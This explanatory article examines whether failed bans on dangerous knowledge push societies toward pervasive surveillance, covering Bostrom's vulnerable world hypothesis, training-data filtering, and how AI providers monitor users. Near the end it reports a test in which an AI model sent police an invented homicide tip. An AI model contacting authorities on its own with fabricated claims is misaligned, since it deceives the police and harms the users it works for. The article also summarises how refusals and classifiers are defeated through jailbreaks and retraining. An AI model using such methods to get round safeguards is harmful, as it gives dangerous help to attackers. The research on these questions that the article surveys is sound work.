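# Whether the failure of bans on dangerous knowledge leads to pervasive surveillance of AI use

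## The argument from failed bans to surveillance

Some knowledge is dangerous, such as the steps for making a nerve agent or the changes that would help a virus spread. Governments, scientific journals and companies have long tried to restrict such knowledge. A knowledge ban is any such attempt, whether through secrecy, censorship or AI systems that withhold certain answers. General-purpose AI makes these bans harder to enforce, because a system trained on much of the scientific literature may give a user the information a ban was meant to hide, or work it out from information that was never restricted.

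When a ban on dangerous knowledge fails, people must either stop the harm some other way or live with it. One option is for a company or government to monitor AI use by recording and examining what users ask AI systems to do. A state can go much further and monitor nearly everyone continuously, which is pervasive surveillance. Some argue that once dangerous knowledge has spread, only pervasive surveillance could prevent a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of this argument, but it is about technology in general and contains little about AI as a source of knowledge.

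### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he attributes more to luck than to careful policy. Balls cannot be put back, meaning that technologies cannot be uninvented. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas and procedures, so knowledge alone could be a black ball.

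Bostrom gives an example by changing the early history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" case, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement would have been enough. He asks what Szilard could have done in that case.

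Keeping the discovery quiet himself isn't enough, because other physicists will have the same idea sooner or later. He also has to persuade the most likely of them not to publish. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them means more people know how to build the bomb. Meanwhile physics keeps advancing, until any inventive student could have an insight that took a genius in 1933.

Suppose next that Szilard persuades the government, and it bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. It can't fully explain the ban without giving the secret away. Expelled students and professors try to guess the reason. Some guess right, and a few of those tell their friends to impress them. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the secret on principle, a disgruntled employee lets it slip, spies carry it abroad, and scientists in other countries discover it themselves. Bostrom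 notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of 100 people who know a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it gets out is 63 per cent. With 500 people, it is above 99 per cent.

The government could try to control the ingredients instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many cities burn, and the authorities punish possession of the forbidden materials with on-the-spot execution. They enforce the rule with paid informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order collapse altogether. Surveillance thus enters the story only after both secrecy and the control of materials have failed.

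The record of secrecy gives Bostrom some support. Since 1946, US law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created. A 1951 act lets defence agencies order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Several US agencies tried and failed to stop the publication of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists argued over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments, the dispute drew attention to them. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap, but he notes that a completely successful suppression would leave no trace in the public record, so the known cases overrepresent failures.

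The history of the real bomb shows that the thought experiment depends on the weapon needing only easily obtained materials, such as glass and a battery. Secrecy failed in the real case too. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the war with help from spies, and by Bostrom's account it would have built one within another year or two without them. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. Because fissile material was hard to make, the world survived the loss of the secret without watching everyone. A failed ban on knowledge leads towards surveillance only where no physical obstacle prevents people from using that knowledge.

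### What the hypothesis claims

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains a black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

He defines that condition by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop forbidden acts in advance, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives differ widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few,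 the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" also has a threshold, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression, the worst economic collapse on record, cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction, to mark the point at which even people who deeply distrust government surveillance might reasonably prefer it to the alternative.

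Easy nukes is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The other types are incentives for powerful states to strike (Type-2a), incentives for many people to each do a little damage (Type-2b), and technologies that destroy by accident even though everyone acted responsibly (Type-0). Domestic surveillance helps most against Type-1. It could increase the danger from states tempted to strike first, since a government with more control over its own people has often been better able to wage war.

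A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous as an easier one if each use does more damage. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. That probably falls short of a Type-1 vulnerability, since most cities would survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. Devastation would take hundreds of separate attackers with the bombs but only one with the biological agent. A monitoring system that stops most attackers would therefore be very successful against the bombs but nearly useless against the biological agent.

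Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four routes to stability

Even if the hypothesis is true, disaster isn't inevitable, because the definition allows for several ways to prevent it. Humanity could restrict technological development, change the distribution of motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise.

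A complete halt to technology would mean stopping inventive activity everywhere on Earth. He considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours narrower restraint, in which physicists might avoid work on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, and funders might speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He expects this to delay the danger, but doubts that it can do more if destruction remains permanently easier than defence. A limit on AI capabilities would be a narrow restraint, so his case against a total halt does not apply to it, though his doubt about how long narrow restraint lasts might.

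Changing people's motives fails because the risk falls much more slowly than the number of dangerous people. Bostrom guesses, without offering data, that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes at least 8,000 among 8 billion people. Even if a huge programme of education and psychiatry halved that number, he estimates that the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one willing user to devastate civilization, or a hundred, or several thousand. If every order of magnitude between one and 8,000 is equally likely, halving the residual cuts the risk by about 8 per cent (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 8,000). Removing 99 of every 100 such people would cut it by only about half.

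Deterrence fails against the same people. By definition they will accept severe personal consequences, so the certainty of getting caught afterwards does not stop them.

The remaining options are policing and governance. A Type-1 vulnerability calls for policing that stops attackers before they act. Bostrom also sees a role for global governance, because the pandemic could start in a single state that declines to monitor its citizens. He compares such a state, even one that refuses because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If he is right, no country could decide on surveillance for itself.

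### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes one form that sufficient policing might take, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers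 of the other ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom also writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim is true only if world GDP is above $112 trillion. He names no GDP figure, and the answer can depend on whether one counts output at market exchange rates or adjusts for purchasing power, which gives a larger total. This matters little, since 1.3 per cent would hardly change the argument. The $140 matters more, and it is a supposition about future prices with no estimate behind it. A thousand wearers would bring in $140,000 a year, which would have to cover the devices, data links, computing and wages of reviewers on duty day and night. Whether that would be enough depends mostly on how rarely the software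 raises an alarm.

Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. He thinks societies could drift into near-total monitoring because each step is convenient, or a frightening vulnerability could push states into a crash programme to build it. If a few great cities were destroyed, he thinks the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

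A system like this takes years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning if a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger explains how anyone could misuse it. So Bostrom suggests that a state might develop the capability in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this raises the risk of oppression.

### An older quarrel: Joy and Kurzweil

The dispute is older than Bostrom's paper. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. He argued that twentieth-century weapons had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity, while the new ones would require only knowledge. Because engineered organisms and tiny machines can copy themselves, he argued, one release could do unlimited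 harm. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy rejected defensive shields because he thought they were either unachievable or as dangerous as what they guard against. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge so that people stop developing the most dangerous technologies. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons.

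This is the most ambitious kind of knowledge ban, since it aims to prevent the knowledge from being created at all. Joy acknowledged that enforcing it would be difficult. Nuclear work had split fairly cleanly into military and civilian parts, and instruments could detect a test from its radioactivity. Genetics and nanotechnology are thoroughly commercial, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from legitimate research across whole industries. He expected this to require verification "on an unprecedented scale", some of it in cyberspace, and to meet strong resistance over the loss of privacy and freedom.

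In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that nobody could shut down nanotechnology as a single project, because it results from a trend towards miniaturization in every branch of engineering, and that a ban on the whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also wanted oversight by regulators, defences that work like an immune system, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

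That reply doesn't include the stronger claim people often credit to Kurzweil, that broad relinquishment would need a totalitarian state. He made it three years later, in evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) said that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would require "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

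Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can cope. Self-replicating software had alarmed people too, and an unregulated industry had kept the damage, by his estimate, to well under a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers. The comparison is weaker than he allows, because computer users can put up with thousands of successful viruses a year, while a single success may be too many with a Type-1 vulnerability. He answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, which is probably right but doesn't show that they would respond in time. He also acknowledged a problem in biology, telling the committee that scientists working on defences have to put their inventions through drug regulators and terrorists don't.

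Joy and Kurzweil see surveillance largely as a requirement for enforcing a ban. In Bostrom's easy-nukes scenario, surveillance is the option left after a ban has failed. The two claims are independent. If both are right, a society that tries to suppress a broad field of dangerous knowledge needs intrusive policing for the ban to succeed, and needs it even more if the ban fails. It can avoid this only if narrow bans, guarded materials and good defences are enough together.

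### The argument with general AI in it

Put general AI in the place of the careless colleague, the spy and the rediscovering student, and the argument goes like this:

1. There is, or will be, knowledge that would let one person or a small group devastate civilization with widely available means.
2. General AI will supply that knowledge to almost anyone who wants it, or rediscover it for them, whatever knowledge bans are in force.
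3. Some of the people who then have the knowledge will use it, and the threat of punishment will not stop them.
4. No other measure, such as guarding materials, building defences or limiting the capability of AI, will keep their attacks below the level of devastation.
5. The authorities can intercept these people reliably enough only by monitoring nearly everyone.
6. So civilization will avoid devastation only under pervasive surveillance.

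The claim that AI makes bans on dangerous knowledge fail is an addition to Bostrom's paper. The paper discusses AI as software that interprets camera feeds, and as one possible source of new weapons or of a reckless race between developers. Bostrom expects secrecy to fail because of leaks, the internet and independent discovery. These reasons don't depend on AI, but general AI could speed up both the discovery and the spread of dangerous knowledge, and it would reach people who have no clever colleagues.

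Anyone who makes the argument must also explain why monitoring AI use would lead to a camera on every neck. If people got dangerous knowledge only from a few companies' chatbots, monitoring those chatbots might be enough. But anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published, without any company seeing the questions. Bostrom remarks that the authorities in the Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. The same cameras would capture a conversation with a model on a home computer. So the pressure for pervasive surveillance grows with the share of capable AI use that providers cannot observe.

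People who discuss this argument tend to conflate three conclusions: that pervasive surveillance is necessary, that it should be adopted, and that it will happen. The numbered version concludes that nothing short of pervasive surveillance would suffice. Someone could accept that and still not recommend surveillance, because they judge it worse than the risk or think the black ball too improbable to justify it. Someone could also recommend surveillance without predicting it, since societies often fail to do what they need to do.

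Bostrom makes a qualified claim that surveillance is necessary. He writes that it "may" be necessary to stabilize a Type-1 vulnerability, and that a general ability to handle vulnerabilities of this type would require it everywhere and in real time. Against particular dangers he recommends much milder steps, such as background checks for laboratory staff, and having a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA to order so that not everyone owns a synthesis machine. These steps would cover only some cases, perhaps only for a while. A vulnerability also closes once people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. His argument therefore doesn't imply that every dangerous piece of knowledge calls for pervasive surveillance, and a reader who wants to apply it to AI has to show that the milder steps would miss the danger in question.

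He says that his analysis gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He adds that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He grants that such powers could protect despotic regimes from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and he explicitly leaves open whether more surveillance would be desirable all things considered. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell covered his TED talk in Vancouver under a headline without these reservations, "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". He had told its reporter that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and Cherwell reported that he conceded "huge downsides" and "massive risks" in the talk. The headline had some basis, though, because his argument that a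 protective system takes years to build, while the warning may last only hours, gives a reason to start early.

The prediction gets the least support from Bostrom. He describes how societies might drift or panic into total monitoring, but he also points to the Cold War, when both superpowers acknowledged the threat for decades and managed only limited disarmament. He expects strong public support for drastic measures after several spectacular attacks, but he thinks the will to act may never form if a danger gives no such warning.

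## Why general AI makes knowledge harder to withhold

The second step of the argument is that general AI will give dangerous knowledge to almost anyone who wants it, despite any bans. To prevent this, developers can leave the knowledge out of a model's training data, remove it after training, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, or restrict who can use the model. Each method stops some people, but the argument holds only if all of them together fail to stop the few who would go to some trouble to cause a catastrophe.

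### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when the developer trains it on an enormous body of text. If the developer deletes the dangerous text first, the model never learns what was in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to see how well this works. They compiled a list of terms typical of dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total.

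The researchers used exam questions about related but harmless facts to avoid testing real weapons knowledge. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was undamaged. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

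A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web can therefore use facts it never learned, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that in that case the user could have searched without the model.

Two later studies found that filtering has a bigger effect on bigger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead of deleting whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on medical exam questions but about normally in other subjects, including biology.

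Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at tasks involving viruses and about as good at everything else, and the difference grew with model size, up to the largest tested, 3 billion parameters. Most of the loss was in a single family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability and, even in the most expensive case, cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

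So the price of computing offers little protection, but an attacker still needs the material that the developer removed, and someone who already has it may have little need for the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle. They note that their harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous one could be much harder to assemble, though nobody has yet measured how much harder.

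Filtering also can't fully remove an ability that rests on general competence. As Maiwald and colleagues scaled up their models, those that had never trained on a viral protein still improved at predicting viral mutations about a third as much as unfiltered models did (36 per cent, with a margin of error from 13 to 60), presumably because some of what holds for other proteins also holds for viral ones.

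### Controls on a finished model

Unlearning is the removal of knowledge from a model after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one version, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Under ordinary questioning it did about as well as filtering, and unlike filtering it also stopped models from using a dangerous passage supplied to them. But further training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid it. An attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with the relevant text could defeat every defence they tried, alone or combined. Rathi and Radford explain that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that a model isn't organised in a way that would let anyone cut one of them out.

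Most chatbots rely on refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This stops casual users and people who ask plainly, but the knowledge is still in the model, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get it out. Anyone able to retrain the model can also train the refusals away.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add classifiers, separate programs that check each question and answer and block the dangerous ones, even when the model itself would comply. Rathi and Radford write that users have found easy ways to jailbreak these too. O'Brien and colleagues, however, expect classifiers to cut the success rate of attacks significantly without stopping all of them. A classifier is already a simple form of monitoring, since it has to check everything users write.

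The developer can also choose who gets the model, ban people who misuse it, and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users it has vetted. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines such a capability to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. The technique is attractive because vaccine researchers and attackers need much of the same knowledge, but it no longer keeps that knowledge from attackers once somebody else releases a comparable model without the restriction.

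### Published models and the four-month lag

Refusals, classifiers and bans all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, which is a separate program, and remove the refusals with some further training. The developer can't ban these users or recall the copies. Filtering the training data is the one safeguard that stays with every copy of the model, but it only helps if every company that publishes a capable model does it.

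How much time the other safeguards gain depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Edwards and Emberson put the average lag since January at four months on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

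In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag in hacking skills alone at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The other open-weight model in the test, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals with little effort.

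The lag isn't shrinking steadily. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking skills, using a newer model, GLM-5.3. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. The model was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, but its safeguards did not block the offensive work.

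These figures describe hacking or average ability, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills. A lag of several months in biology is plausible, but these tests didn't measure it. AISI also doesn't claim to know whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

A few months' delay is valuable for software because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has the same tools. Where a fix takes years or doesn't exist, the delay only postpones the problem. The delay also depends on companies continuing to publish their models, which they or their governments could stop.

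### Recipes for ruin

Every method so far requires someone to know what to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from about 24,000 documents on topics that experts had already identified. If an AI system discovers something dangerous that nobody has written down, developers have no documents to delete and no examples for building a classifier.

The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that such discoveries are likely. He starts from the claim that deep understanding of the world is inherently dual use, because it gives people more power to change things in general. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology possible, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and in his view nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. He argues that people will want AI systems that are very good at finding out how the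 world works, and that those systems will find dangerous truths close to the useful ones.

Some of those truths might be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and deploy, and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90 per cent of people. He treats this as the same idea as Bostrom's, though Bostrom's threshold is only 15 per cent. Nielsen is writing about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost any cognitive task and can act in the physical world, and he says explicitly that he is not describing today's chatbots.

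He also thinks that refusals and similar guardrails are unstable because they depend on people agreeing which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies, open-source groups and people who value knowledge for its own sake will disagree about this. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simpler goal, which anyone can pursue and check against the world. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

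Nielsen argues that an AI system that is good at putting together scattered findings adds a great deal even if every fact is public, because this is a large part of what an outstanding scientist does. He concedes that the common objection, that a determined person could already find this material in the scientific literature, was reasonable when AI systems were weaker.

The weak point in Nielsen's argument is the step from knowledge being dual use to its being easy to turn into a weapon. Quantum mechanics is his best example of dual use, but the weapons it led to still need fissile material. He recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to build a bomb, and that Taylor's published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material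 is so hard to get. Materials may be less of an obstacle in biology, but that doesn't follow from knowledge being dual use. Nielsen grants that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, and that the case for concern rests partly on toy models and heuristic arguments.

His example of mirror bacteria shows that restraint sometimes works. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise. Many of the researchers who had been working on some of the basic elements out of curiosity published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work. Voluntary restraint may work when a danger depends on the cooperation of a small group of specialists, but it would be much less likely to work if an AI system could do their part for anyone who asked.

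The filtering experiments offer some evidence against Nielsen. In both studies that varied model size, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, so the larger models did not make up for the missing knowledge. But these were small models that could not carry out research, so the result is weak evidence about a system that can run experiments and reason its way to an answer over weeks.

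### From knowledge to use

Nobody can teach vaccine researchers a dual-use fact and keep it from attackers forever, but the two groups use it differently. If withholding it fails, the authorities can still intervene in what people do with it, such as what they ask an AI system to help with, what they buy, or what they make in a laboratory.

A company can delete virology papers from its training data without learning anything about its users, but if it answers virology questions only for legitimate purposes, it has to find out who is asking and why. It also has to keep checking, because an honest researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. No company makes these checks when an attacker runs an open-weight model at home.

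Nielsen (2023) had followed this reasoning to its conclusion two years earlier in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He observed that making AI safe would have to succeed for every such system, ever, which "seems to require an all-seeing surveillance regime". He called this a fraught path and wondered whether people could instead watch one another and the authorities, so that the state would not be the only observer, but he did not work the idea out. Surveillance also follows only if controlling use requires watching people. A government that sells a dangerous ingredient only to registered laboratories is also controlling use, and it can do so without observing anyone else.

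### How much AI has helped so far

Even if developers can't withhold the knowledge, the argument holds only if that knowledge makes a practical difference. The most direct test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and all had internet access. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely.

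The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

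The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people get them. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

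The trial shows even less about 2026 models. Newer systems may make fewer of the errors that held the participants back, and people are getting better at using them. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and they point to demonstrations in which AI sped up expert researchers' work. AI could help a small team with some training more than it helps a novice, but no trial of this size has tested such a team.

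The results are quite different for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, although on one long-form virology test they did no better than people with only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, and by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues still mostly failed, even though the models they used already did well on such tests.

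Developers have been more cautious than the trial suggests is necessary. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use biological and similar weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. Both statements reflect how much evidence of safety the companies require, and neither measures the risk. Claude Opus 4 was among the models that participants in the trial could use. The companies' caution is compatible with the trial's result, because the models may have a modest effect that is hard either to rule out or to demonstrate.

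Past attackers with more than a novice's knowledge have still fallen short of their aims. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with significant scientific expertise. By one historian's account, it made enough sarin to kill more than four million people. Its repeated attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI will supply the competence such groups lacked. To do that, AI would have to help with laboratory work, where the trial found at most a modest benefit, and with spreading the agent, which the trial did not test.

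The claim that developers can't reliably withhold knowledge already in the literature is close to established. Every safeguard that a company adds after pretraining fails once someone publishes a comparable model, which has recently taken months. Filtering the training data might still hold back people who lack the missing material, but only if everyone who publishes models does it. The claim that almost anyone could then turn the knowledge into a weapon is a forecast, and the one large trial gives it little support. The claim that AI will discover new and easy means of destruction is also a forecast, about systems more capable than any examined in the filtering studies or the trial. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and participants who have some laboratory training would do more to settle the matter than further scores on written tests.

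## What monitoring AI use consists of

Large AI providers already collect information about who their users are and what they ask, mainly to enforce their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the easier to study, because it publishes how long it keeps its records and because reporters traced several police investigations in the second half of 2026 back to it.

### From sign-up to police report

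Monitoring starts with the account. Almost anyone who signs up leaves a trace, such as an email address, a payment card or an IP address. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic may also ask people on its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), but not business customers, to prove their age or identity. It reserves the right to do this "in certain circumstances" but doesn't explain what they are, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the checks apply to users the company has flagged and collect facial geometry.

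A contractor called Persona runs the checks. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports Anthropic's assurance that the data stays between the user, Persona and Anthropic unless valid legal process requires disclosure. The Next Web describes a security incident in which roughly 2,500 accessible files were found on a US government-authorised server holding Persona data, though it is unclear how sensitive the files were.

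The company then records the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a consumer deletes disappears from the chat history at once and from the company's storage within 30 days. If the user allows Anthropic to train models on their chats, it may keep them for up to five years with identifying details removed. If its automated safety systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so deleting a flagged chat doesn't necessarily erase it. The scores can outlast the text by five years, during which the company would know that a conversation was classified as harmful but could no longer check whether the classification was right.

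Nobody could read all these conversations, so software sorts them first. The classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers can also flag a conversation for later review. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's documentation describes specialised classifiers that each look for one type of violation in real time. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI* (2026), citing The American Prospect, quotes the company as saying it also tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". It is unclear how much that process draws on chats.

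When the software rates a conversation as serious enough, an employee may read it and decide what to do. The law professor Robert Diab warns in The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* that reporting every suspicious message could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, so a provider has to choose how much the software passes on. Companies also have people read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes contractors who judged the quality of the output from Microsoft Copilot's image editor and could see the prompts and photos that people gave it.

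The mildest response is for the model to refuse or for a classifier to block the exchange. The company can also suspend or ban the account, and in a few cases it goes to the police. In August 2026 a San Francisco man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". The company banned the account and told the police four days after the message. By early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

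Anthropic has more latitude when it volunteers information than when it answers a government's request. When a government asks for data, the company generally insists on valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies that threaten imminent physical harm or death. For disclosures nobody has requested, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* quotes the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, under which Anthropic may disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

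Anthropic reported receiving no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that this count excludes referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative. All three cases that Freedom Bunker describes, in San Francisco, Florida and South Korea, began with such a referral. The published figures therefore don't show how often the company reports its users.

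Some reports come from AI models rather than human reviewers. In July 2026, during an automated test, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and the company told the police about it 81 days later.

### Stronger models, longer records

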